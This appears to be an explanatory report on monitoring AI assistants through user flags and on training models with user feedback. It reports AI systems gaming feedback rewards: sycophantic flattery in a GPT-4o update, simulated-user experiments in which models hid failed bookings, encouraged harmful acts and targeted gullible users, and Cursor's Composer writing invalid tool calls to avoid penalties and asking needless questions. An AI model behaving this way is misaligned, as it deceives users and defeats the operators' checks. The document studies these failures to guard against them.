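Grouping the flags by topic makes the fault much easier to detect. Suppose software sorts them into 200 topics, each of which normally gets half a flag a day, or 3.5 a week. The fault raises its topic to three flags a day, or 21 a week. If the operator sets the alarm at 12 flags on one topic in a week, the faulty topic will typically reach that number in about four days, after about 200 wrong answers. Across all 200 topics, this threshold will produce about three false alarms a year.

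An operator can group thumbs-down flags by topic even when users leave no comment, because the operator usually has the conversation and can see what the user asked. Choosing the right groups is harder. If the cause is a bad translation into Hindi, the flags will be spread thinly over dozens of topics, and only a count by language will reveal it. An operator should count the same flags in several ways, such as by topic, language, model version and type of complaint, and raise the threshold to allow for the extra comparisons.

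Social media users informally grouped their complaints in April 2025, when enough of them reported the same fault in a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew it. Dai and colleagues point out that examples of the fault spread because they were easy to produce and often funny. Examples of a wrong benefit deadline that affects 50 people a day would probably not spread in the same way.

But grouping can't compensate for a very low reporting rate. If users flag only 0.5% of the wrong deadlines, flags on the topic rise from 3.5 a week to about 5.3, and the chance of an alarm in any given week is less than 1%. The assistant would be giving 350 wrong answers a week about deadlines that matter a good deal to the people asking, and many of those people may be the least likely to flag.

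When an alarm goes off, reviewers should first read the flags on that topic to see whether they share a cause. If they do, the operator can search all recent answers for the same mistake and correct them for the users who never complained. In the example, the operator would find about 200 wrong answers from a dozen flags. The operator should also decide beforehand who has the authority to withdraw an update, since the alarm may go off when the people who usually decide are away.

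### Why a fall in flags is hard to interpret

The same alarm can also detect a fall in flags, but a fall is harder to interpret than a rise. In another hypothetical example, the assistant gives 50,000 answers a day, including 2,000 failures. Users flag 80 of the failures and 20 good answers. Four different changes could each reduce the total from 100 flags to 60.

| What changed | Failures a day | Flags on failures | False flags | All flags |
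|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2,000 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| The assistant makes half as many mistakes | 1,000 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Users notice half as many of its mistakes | 2,000 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| The operator moves the flag button into a menu | 2,000 | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Frequent flaggers leave and quieter users replace them | 2,000 | 48 | 12 | 60 |

Reviewing the flags more carefully wouldn't show whether the assistant has improved or its mistakes have become more convincing, because reviewers would confirm two-thirds of the flags in either case.

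The operator also needs a random audit of, say, 1,000 reviews before the fall and another 1,000 after it. If the assistant had really improved, reviewers would find about 40 failures before and 20 after, a difference that chance would rarely produce. In the other three cases, they would find about 40 both times.

If the audit finds no improvement, the operator can take other measurements to distinguish between the remaining explanations. To test whether users notice mistakes, it can ask a random sample of them whether anything was wrong with a particular recent answer, then compare their replies with the reviewers' verdicts. The replies will probably overstate how much users notice unprompted, because asking may lead them to look for mistakes. To measure the effect of a new menu, the operator can keep the old button for a randomly chosen half of users and compare the two groups' flag rates.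 To check whether frequent flaggers have left, it can calculate the flag rate among only those people who used the assistant both before and after the fall.

These checks matter most after a redesign or a model update, when several things often change at once. A new version might make fewer mistakes but also write more fluently, so that users miss more of the mistakes that remain. The operator would then see flags fall sharply, but only part of the drop would reflect better answers.

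### When silence counts as success

An operator may have little incentive to find out that a fall in flags is a bad sign, because every flag it reviews costs money and may make the product look worse. Some businesses even count the lack of a complaint as evidence that the assistant solved the problem.

Intercom charges for each conversation that its customer-service bot, Fin, resolves. According to a post on the company's user forum, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), a conversation counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped, or stops replying without asking for a human. According to a reply in bosbeest's forum thread *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, a customer who stops replying must be silent for 24 hours before the conversation counts. Conversations in which the customer gave up or believed a wrong answer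 can therefore count as resolved.

Intercom cancels the resolution if the customer reopens the same conversation. The first post asks whether anyone tracks customers who come back another way, such as by phone. *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* reviews four weeks of another Intercom customer's conversations. Fin was involved in 40 and was credited with resolving 16, but by the customer's count it had not solved nine of those 16. This small sample from one dissatisfied customer is weak evidence of Fin's typical performance, but it shows that a count of resolutions can be much higher than the number of problems solved.

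A better measure is the *recontact rate*, the share of customers who get in touch again after the bot has supposedly resolved their problem. A user asked Intercom for it in *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (2026), and the forum now marks the request as released. The rate counts people who left without a solution and tried again, but it misses those who gave up and those who haven't yet found out that the answer was wrong.

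Customers may also stay silent because they cannot find a person to complain to. The CFPB's 2023 report *Chatbots in consumer finance* describes this problem. All ten of the largest US commercial banks used chatbots, and about 98 million people used a bank's chatbot in 2022. The report cites an estimate that a chatbot saves about $0.70 per conversation compared with a human agent.

Customers complained to the bureau of "doom loops", in which a bot repeats the same unhelpful steps and offers no way to reach a person. One had a credit card payment due that day and expected a late fee because the virtual assistant "kept sending me in circles". Another had received a demand for a debt they said they didn't owe, but the chat kept telling them to log in to an account they didn't have. The bureau also warned that some bots recognise a dispute only if the customer uses particular words, which is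 especially hard on people with limited English. PBS's *Customer service chatbots used by banks raises concerns for consumer watchdog* reports that the bureau's finding extends to older customers.

These complaints show that the problem existed but not how common it was. The people in the report managed to find a regulator and describe what went wrong, and others in the same loops presumably did neither.

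Operators can be tempted to make the option to ask for a person harder to find. Suppose a bot handles 10,000 conversations a week, and in 1,000 of them the customer asks for a person. The operator counts the other 9,000 as resolved, a rate of 90%. If the operator then hides the option and half of those 1,000 customers give up, the resolution rate rises to 95% and staff have 500 fewer conversations to handle, even though the bot's answers have not changed.

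The bureau's attitude to complaints has changed since 2023. Under its earlier leadership, it planned rules on doom loops, and the consumer group Consumer Reports sent it recommendations. The acting director writes in the CFPB's *Semi-Annual Report of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, which covers the period to the end of 2025, that the bureau is working to reverse the previous leadership's "abuses and overreach". That makes a new rule on reaching a human unlikely for now.

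*Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (WTOP, 2026) also cites consumer advocates and former employees who say the bureau seems to be discouraging complaints. The bureau describes its system as "overwhelmed by fictitious claims" and has proposed a complaints team 40% smaller than at the start of 2025. False complaints are a burden, and the volume did double. But making it harder to complain would also put off people with genuine problems, and the bureau could not tell from the lower total how many of the lost complaints were genuine.

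An operator can reduce the temptation to suppress flags by not giving staff targets for fewer flags or more resolutions. It could instead ask them to lower the failure rate found by the random audit and raise the reporting rate. A team can't improve both numbers by hiding the flag button. Someone outside the team should draw and review the audit sample, because the team may be tempted to make the audit easier. It would also help to have an employee without special access try to reach a human through the assistant every month and record how long it takes.

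### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act includes a duty to monitor AI systems after release and a right to complain about them. A July 2026 amendment postponed many of the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Act in general, including the right to complain |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission's guidance on monitoring plans |
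| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as employment, education and access to essential services |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers of high-risk systems to actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on how each system performs throughout its lifetime, and to have a written monitoring plan. The data may come from the organisations that use the system or from other sources, so user flags could qualify, but the article does not mention flags or random audits. The Commission's guidance, which will include a template for the plan, may be more specific.

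Sources give different starting dates for this duty. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists it as applying from 2 August 2026 to some AI in regulated products. In the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the Commission explains that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, so duties that depend on those rules have no practical effect before then. The Commission was describing its proposal, but the final amendment postpones the classification rules in the same way. In practice, the monitoring duty therefore begins in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, which are the dates Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives for the high-risk rules.

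Many assistants will never fall under the rules. The Commission lists customer-service chatbots among its examples of systems that are not high-risk. An assistant that helps decide who gets a welfare payment is more likely to be covered than one that explains a bank's opening hours.

The right to complain is broader. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85* reproduces the text, under which anyone with grounds to think that someone has infringed the Act may complain to the relevant authority. The authority must take complaints into account in its supervision. A wrong answer is not in itself an infringement, so this right does not replace a flag button.

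Where a complaint goes depends on who built the assistant. The European Commission's AI Office supervises most assistants whose developer also built the underlying model, which should include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It also supervises AI within very large platforms, such as Instagram and YouTube. National authorities handle most of the rest, though the Future of Privacy Forum reports that several countries have not yet appointed theirs.

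The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* accepts complaints to the AI Office in any official EU language. People must describe the alleged infringement, say where it happened and give their name and contact details. The office keeps complaints confidential, but according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, only people with a professional connection to a provider can report anonymously. Having to give a name could deter users who worry about who will read their complaint.

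A complaint can nevertheless lead to action well beyond the single case. The July amendment allows, but does not require, the AI Office to use its investigative powers in response to one, even before it opens a formal investigation. It can order a company to give it access to an AI system and to keep relevant data, and it can fine companies that break the rules.

Unlike Articles 72 and 85, the EU's Directive 2023/2673 requires some financial firms to let users reach a person. From 19 June 2026, consumers buying a financial service at a distance can insist on human help if the seller uses online tools such as chatbots. The right applies before the contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. In the United States, the CFPB argued in a 2023 report that existing law already limits what banks can leave to a chatbot, because they must recognise and investigate certain disputes however the customer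 raises them. A bank whose chatbot fails to recognise a dispute may therefore be breaking the law even if no rule requires it to offer human help.

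## What models learn when user feedback is the reward

An operator that finds a fault through flags can fix it by hand or train the model on the flags. Training takes less work but gives the operator much less control over what changes.

### The incentive in the flag formula

Suppose the only reward is a penalty of one point for every flag. The average reward per answer is then

−P(flag) = −[f·n·s + (1 − f)·g]

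As before, *f* is the failure rate, *n* the chance that a user notices a failure, *s* the chance that they then flag it, and *g* the chance of a flag on a good answer. Training can raise the reward by lowering any of the four. The table halves each one in turn, starting from the same invented values as before: f = 0.05, n = 0.4, s = 0.05 and g = 0.0005.

| Change | Flags per 1,000 answers | Failures per 1,000 | Failures nobody notices |
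|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.48 | 50 | 30 |
| The model makes half as many mistakes | 0.99 | 25 | 15 |
| Users notice half as many mistakes | 0.98 | 50 | 40 |
| Users report half as many of those they notice | 0.98 | 50 | 30 |
| Users flag half as many good answers | 1.24 | 50 | 30 |

Halving *n* removes f·n·s/2 flags per answer. Halving *f* removes slightly less, f·(n·s − g)/2, because each corrected failure becomes a good answer, and users occasionally flag those too. The difference is about one flag in 80,000 answers, far too small to affect a real training run. But the reward doesn't favour halving *f*, the real improvement, either, so training will favour whichever change is easier to make. On a hard question, it may be easier to write a more convincing wrong answer than to find the right one.

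For some questions, the reward discourages the right answer. Replacing a failure with a good answer changes the chance of a flag from n·s to *g*, so it raises the reward only if n·s is larger than *g*. In the example, n·s is 2% and *g* is 0.05%, so correcting mistakes raises the reward substantially on average. But on some topics users may prefer the mistake, as the Bangalore participants who wanted antibiotics for a cold probably did. If such users flagged 3% of answers that correctly advised rest and 0.5% of answers that wrongly recommended antibiotics (again invented numbers), every 100 corrections would bring 2.5 more flags. Training would then push the model towards recommending antibiotics even if it could already give the right advice.

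A model can also avoid flags without stating anything false. It can leave out the weakness in a business plan, or give an answer too vague for anyone to object to.

### How a small preference becomes a large change

Users don't need to dislike the truth very much for this to matter. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how far training shifts a model when its reward slightly favours agreement. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training on a reward learned from people's judgments. Developers normally limit how far the model may move from its starting version. In the ideal case, the result of such training is

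new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and β measures how hard the training pushes. If a model has two possible answers to a question, training multiplies the odds between them by e^(β × difference in reward).

In an invented example, users ask questions that reveal a false belief, and the model initially agrees with them 30% of the time and corrects them 70% of the time. Users flag 4% of the corrections and 1% of the agreements, so agreeing scores 0.03 points higher on average. The model ends up agreeing 37% of the time with β at 10, 66% with β at 50, and 90% with β at 100. The flag rates are the same in all three cases, and users don't flag 96% of the corrections.

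Some developers instead have the model write several answers and keep the one with the highest reward. Suppose 30% of the model's answers agree with the user, the other 70% correct the user, and agreement always scores higher. The highest-scoring of four answers will then agree with the user unless all four are corrections. The chance of that is 0.7⁴, or 24%, so the share of agreement rises from 30% to 76%.

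Shapira and colleagues prove that when training optimizes only weakly for reward, it shifts the model toward whichever kind of answer has the higher average reward. Under stronger optimization, a few answers with extremely high rewards can outweigh the average. They also show that training can amplify bad answers only if the model's answers vary. If the model in the example agreed with the false belief only once in 10,000 answers, it would agree fewer than five times in 10,000 after training, even with β at 50.

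In the paper's experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common, and the models' behaviour drifted in every configuration tested. As a remedy, the paper derives the smallest penalty on agreement that would keep sycophancy from rising. To apply this penalty, a developer would need a separate way to measure agreement, because a thumbs-down doesn't record whether the answer agreed with the user.

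### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a real product is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. According to OpenAI, the update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed other things, including memory and how recent the training data was.

Before its release, the new version did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations and in its A/B tests, in which a small group of users gets the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four of them said that users preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

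The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the new version overdid its praise of users and its attempts to keep conversations going. OpenAI released it anyway because users had liked it, and later described the decision as "the wrong call". OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing, although some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy.

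OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, and users started complaining at once. When one of them jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT answered that it had potential. Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It isn't clear why the test users had liked something the public mocked. People may enjoy flattery in their own conversations and recognise it as flattery only when they see everyone else getting it too.

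OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, from 2 May, suggests in an "early assessment" that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It adds that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account reports retraining the model without the thumbs data, which would have shown how much that reward contributed.

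According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's teams reached a firmer conclusion, that they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. This is plausible but probably not the whole explanation, because the late-March version that OpenAI restored was sycophantic too. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot that way. In its first account, OpenAI also said that it already used thumbs ratings to shape its models, so what changed in April may have been how it used them.

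In the first account, OpenAI also promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That could help with advice that people come to regret. But the April version brought people back more often, so a reward based on return visits would have favoured it too. The changes in the second account look more useful because they depend less on what users like. OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each launch and would block a release over problems with the model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good.

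### An experiment with simulated users

OpenAI changed several things at once, which makes the effect of the ratings impossible to isolate from outside. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, isolated it by training models on user feedback alone. The users were simulated. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its developer had already trained to be safe, and repeated four steps:

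1. The model talks with simulated users, whose opening situations come from a pool of about 130,000.
2. A second language model plays the user and rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers treat the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. They train the model to make replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second less likely, then start again with the updated model.

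They continued until the ratings stopped rising. The model learned harmful behaviour in all four settings they tried.

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants approval for something harmful, such as gambling or taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, and the user cannot see this | To hide the error |
| Advice on a decision | The user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | To leave out the risks, so that more users go ahead |
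| Politics | The user's question reveals their opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

In the booking setting, the simulated users tended to give low ratings when the assistant admitted that the tool had failed. In effect, they were flagging a true but unwelcome answer. To avoid those ratings, the model learned to tell the user that the booking had gone through, question whether the trip was a good idea, or keep asking for details as if nothing had happened.

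The original model had behaved almost entirely well, apart from some of its advice on risky decisions, yet harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The same pattern appeared in Google's open Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the Llama model.

#### Harm aimed at a few users

Most real users would presumably not reward a therapy chatbot for recommending drugs, so the researchers varied the share of therapy users who did. The assistant's memory held a short profile of each user, describing some as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and others as independent. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

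The model could learn which users to target even when their profiles didn't call them gullible. In another version of the experiment, half the users rewarded harmful replies, and the profiles differed only in favourite colour. Users who rewarded harmful replies liked red and the rest liked blue, and the model learned to encourage the ones who liked red. When both groups started with identical messages and profiles, the model had to rely on how the conversation went. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded harmful replies and 20% of conversations with the others.

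This targeting happens because training maximizes the average reward. Each conversation is rated separately, so a model that can tell two groups of users apart gets the highest average by giving each group what that group rewards. Good feedback from the other 98% of users doesn't protect the 2%, because it only trains the model in how to treat users like the 98%.

Scores on published tests of sycophancy and toxic language often stayed about the same after training, and the model that targeted 2% of users matched the original model's scores. A random audit could also miss the harmful behavior. If a tenth of an assistant's conversations were about personal problems, and 2% of those contained harmful encouragement, two out of three audits of 200 conversations would find none. An operator worried about this should draw a separate, larger sample from personal conversations.

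#### Safety data and AI judges as filters

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix existing safety training data into every round. Even when this data made up 75% of the training mix, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. It did improve the models' scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on those scores might conclude that the problem was gone.

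The second remedy used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. The researchers tried a plain instruction, a longer set of principles and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

The filter fell short for different reasons in different settings. In therapy and politics, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones that passed. In booking, the filter stopped the false confirmations, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. The judge missed many of these attempts, even though it could see the failed tool call and had been told that hiding errors from users was deception. This behaviour may be worse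 for an operator than false confirmations, because customers with a false confirmation will eventually find they have no room, while those talked out of booking may never complain.

#### Whether simulated users are good enough evidence

The ratings all came from language models playing users, and a model playing a gullible patient may reward replies that would alarm a real one. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic: the booking tool fails every time, and in the advice setting the risky choices turn out well for the user. They say they wanted to show that such behaviour can arise, not to measure how common it is, and that it could arise even if only a small minority of real users gave this kind of feedback. Repeating the training with real people would be expensive and, for conversations about addiction or violence, ethically difficult.

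Their point about a minority is fairly convincing, given that Claude users gave a higher share of thumbs up to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or decisions. But the simulation also makes learning easier by providing a rating for every reply. Suppose that 2% of an assistant's users reward harmful replies and that users rate one message in 1,000. A million messages would then include only about 20 ratings from those users. A reward model might still learn something from so few ratings, especially if they were similar, but nobody has shown that it would.

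### Do the errors become harder for people to spot?

Williams and colleagues also cite *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), a study with real people that tested whether training on a reward that imitates human approval makes a model's mistakes harder to detect. The study measured *n* in the flag formula.

The researchers trained small models on two tasks. In one, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program, and the reward depended on whether the program passed the two simplest tests available. The researchers chose this reward because they had noticed that people tend to check programs with a few simple tests. They then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which. The readers had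 three minutes for each answer and the students had ten.

After training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers, but the share that was correct barely changed. In one of the two reading experiments, the share of wrong answers that people caught fell from 53% to 30%, not far from the halving of *n* in the table above. In programming, it fell from 70% to 52%. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote.

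Much of this result may come from mistakes in the experiment. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, describes what they consider major bugs in the code. In the reading task, the model that assigned the reward never saw the passage, so it could not tell a correct answer from a persuasive one. The model in training saw only the beginning of the passage, too little to answer about 88% of the questions. When Chandna and colleagues corrected these problems in one of the reading experiments and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy to more than 70% and the misleading behaviour did not appear. They did not repeat the tests with people or rerun the programming experiment. The original team defended the design, saying that real reviewers often can't read a long source either.

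The study is therefore weak evidence about training in which the raters have the facts. Carroll also helped lead the simulated-user experiments, for which the study now provides only limited support. The flawed version may still fairly represent training on raw flags. Someone who asks an assistant about a tax rule usually hasn't read the rule, so a reward learned from such users has the same gap as a reward model that wasn't given the passage.

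Later experiments also suggest that training on an audience's approval can make a model less truthful. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two small open models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, using the messages that simulated audiences preferred. Problems such as false claims and encouragement of unsafe behaviour increased in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. In the two exceptions, one of the models spread less disinformation on social media after training.

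Many of the increases were small in absolute terms. For example, the share of one model's sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. El and Zou also showed people pairs of product descriptions, one written by the other model before training and one after. The participants chose the later version 56% of the time, so the gain in appeal was not limited to the simulated audience. That model's rate of misrepresentation had risen only from 2.3% to 2.6%, so most of the descriptions people preferred were presumably accurate. Approval and accuracy can both rise on most answers while a small share gets worse.

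### Meta's experiment with "love" reactions

Meta has tested this kind of training on its own users. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to leave a heart, which Meta calls a love reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that they do this for about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. Hearts express praise rather than flag problems, but training on either makes user reactions the reward.

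The researchers chose hearts partly because they correlated with continued use. When the share of a new user's first-day messages with hearts was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the person was still active in the second week were 8% higher. A similar rise in thumbs-down ratings was associated with 7% lower odds. These relationships may not be causal, since people who already like the chatbot may both leave hearts and come back.

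Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million responses to predict which would get a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when Meta tested those versions on users. A developer could use such a model to find out before a release whether people are likely to enjoy the new version.

They then trained three versions of the chatbot. All three used a weight of 0.7 on the helpfulness reward and 0.3 on the safety reward, and differed only in the weight on hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

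| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is real but small in absolute terms. The rate of hearts rose from 0.1% to 0.128% of messages, or 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. According to the paper's introduction, helpfulness and safety were maintained, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in the helpfulness score. That score comes from another reward model, trained on paid annotators' judgments, so the fall doesn't prove that users got worse help. Safety scores also fell in both versions trained on hearts.

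The rise in "bye" was reward hacking. Users often leave a heart as they finish a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. Training turned this correlation into a habit of ending conversations. The aggressive version overused phrases like "bye, sending love!", and when one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it said goodbye every time. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. A model can therefore learn to write messages that tend to accompany good feedback without making the conversation any better.

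The reward model also gave low scores to some correct refusals, because users rarely leave a heart when the chatbot turns them down. This is the same problem as with true but unwelcome answers. Filtering these examples out of the training data helped only slightly, and the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

The chatbot's clearest change was a more cheerful tone, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Relationships are also among the subjects where the study of Claude's ratings found the most potential for disempowerment, so some of the largest apparent gains came in conversations where approval is hardest to trust. Han and colleagues consider the moderate version a reasonable balance. They suggest that a future version could reward hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, which should avoid rewarding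 pointless goodbyes, but they have not tested this.

### Cursor's coding models

Programmers who use a coding model give AI developers a better signal than a heart reaction, because they keep code that works and complain about code that doesn't. Cursor uses these signals to train its coding models.

Cursor's Tab model suggests code as the programmer types. Cursor reports that after training on users' reactions, a new version of Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and the share that users accepted rose by 28%. If both numbers are relative changes and programmers otherwise typed the same amount of code, the number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), but users had fewer bad ones to ignore, which is an improvement.

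*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a similar process for Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands. Cursor collects users' reactions to the current version, converts them into rewards, updates the model and runs automated tests. If nothing has got significantly worse, it releases the update. The cycle takes about five hours, so users can get several new versions in a day.

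In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, this training increased the measure of edits that stayed in users' code by 2.3%. It reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.1% and response time by 10.3%. These gains are modest and come from one test, but Cursor can repeat the cycle many times.

Composer also learned two ways around the reward. One involved "tool calls", which the model has to write in a fixed format to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so those examples could not count against the model. Composer began to write invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor stopped this by counting those examples as failures.

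The second problem was that Composer learned to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. This problem was harder to define because asking is sometimes right. Suppose, for illustration, that an edit the user keeps scores 1 point, an edit the user rejects scores −3, and a question scores 0. Editing then has a positive expected score only if the user is more than 75% likely to keep the result. Below that, a question has the higher expected score even when the request is clear. The share of responses containing an edit fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

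A developer who trains on flags would face the same problem with refusals and vague answers. If the model is not penalized for saying nothing, but a useful answer can draw a flag, the safest policy is to answer as little as possible. The reward needs some credit for helping and a rule for answers that get no score.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training gives a model more to exploit but also makes the hacks easier to catch, because real users notice when their work isn't getting done, while in a simulation a model that cheats just gets a higher score. They treat each hack as a bug report about the reward, which reasonably describes the two problems they found. Both left visible traces, such as broken calls or missing edits.

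User feedback works less well for mistakes that users don't see. Participants in the Python experiment, for example, missed most of the silent defects. Cursor normally gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and many silent defects would take longer to surface. An update that made defects harder to spot would leave more edits in place and prompt fewer complaints, so both of Cursor's measures of user satisfaction would improve. To detect this, the company would have to test a sample of accepted edits.

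## Training on flags that people have reviewed

To find out whether users are accepting defective answers, someone has to judge answers that users did not flag. Developers can also use those judgments in training, so that a mistake users miss lowers the reward as much as one they notice. How well this works depends on what developers use flags to determine.

| What a flag decides | How the assistant changes | Main weakness |
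|---|---|---|
| The reward itself | Training makes similar answers less likely | Hiding a failure raises the reward, and so does withholding an unwelcome truth |
| Which answers an expert labels | Training uses the expert's verdict or correction | Experts see only what users noticed and reported |
| What enters a knowledge base or test set | Staff add a missing fact, or test later versions on the question | Most entries concern visible failures, and a wrong entry can affect everyone who asks |
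| Nothing in training | Staff read the flags and look for causes | The developer gives up a cheap source of training data |

Meta and Cursor made user reactions part of the reward. At the Bangalore eye hospital, a senior surgeon instead chose which corrections to add to CataractBot's knowledge base. This puts no pressure on the model to avoid flags. A test set built from flags creates some pressure, because developers keep the versions that score well on it. It will also overrepresent immediately visible failures. In the earlier invented example, these made up 20% of all failures but would make up 77% of the test set.

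Keeping flags out of training preserves them as an independent check only if developers don't also use flag rates to choose between model versions. OpenAI released its April 2025 update partly because users in A/B tests liked it, and choosing releases this way also optimizes for user reactions. Han and colleagues recommend using predicted hearts to block bad releases, but only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality, instruction-following and safety. They found that their heart-predicting model seemed poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones.

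### Penalising only confirmed flags

Suppose a reviewer reads every flagged answer, and the model loses a point only when the reviewer confirms a failure. If the reviewer is always right, the average penalty per answer falls from f·n·s + (1 − f)·g to

f·n·s

Review removes the false-flag term, so the model no longer loses reward for telling users something true that they dislike. In the earlier hypothetical example, training on raw flags favoured answers that wrongly recommended antibiotics, because users flagged only 0.5% of them. After review, the correct advice to rest receives no penalty, while the antibiotics answer still receives an average penalty of 0.005 points. Training therefore favours the correct advice, but only slightly, because users leave 99.5% of the wrong answers unflagged.

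Training on reviewed flags still rewards an assistant for hiding failures from users. The penalty is proportional to both the failure rate and *n*, the chance that users notice a failure, so halving *n* lowers the penalty as much as halving the failure rate does. More careful reviewers cannot change this, because they never see the failures that users missed.

### Adding answers that nobody flagged

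The developer can remove the advantage of hiding failures from users by also reviewing a random share *q* of the unflagged answers. Each failure found there gets a penalty of 1/q points, the same weighting that gives an unbiased estimate of unreported failures. With a 1% audit, the penalty is 100 points. Let *r* be the chance that a reviewer recognises a failure, and assume for now that reviewers never mistake a good answer for a failure. The average penalty is then

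f·n·s·r + f·(1 − n·s)·q·(1/q)·r = f·r

The left-hand term covers flagged failures and the right-hand term covers unflagged ones. Since *q* cancels out, every failure deducts *r* points on average whether or not a user flagged it, and the total no longer contains *n* or *s*.

The table shows the average penalty per 1,000 answers. The values are the same invented ones as before (f = 0.05, n = 0.4, s = 0.05 and g = 0.0005), and reviewers initially recognise every failure.

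| Change | Raw flags | Confirmed flags | Confirmed flags and audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.48 | 1.00 | 50 |
| The model makes half as many mistakes | 0.99 | 0.50 | 25 |
| Users notice half as many mistakes | 0.98 | 0.50 | 50 |
| Users flag half as many good answers | 1.24 | 1.00 | 50 |
| Reviewers recognise half as many failures | 1.48 | 0.50 | 25 |

With the audit, a model can no longer raise its reward by hiding mistakes from users, but it can still do so by hiding them from reviewers.

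A developer who updates the model on live conversations, as Cursor does, can apply these penalties directly. Other developers can train a reward model to predict the reviewers' verdicts, but they need to keep the weights, or the reward model will learn mostly from the kinds of failure that users flag.

### What the audit costs

The drawback is noise. With a 1% audit and no review of flags, about one answer in 2,000 receives a penalty of 100 and the rest receive nothing. The variance, which measures how widely the penalty is spread around its average, is

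0.0005 × 100² − 0.05² ≈ 5

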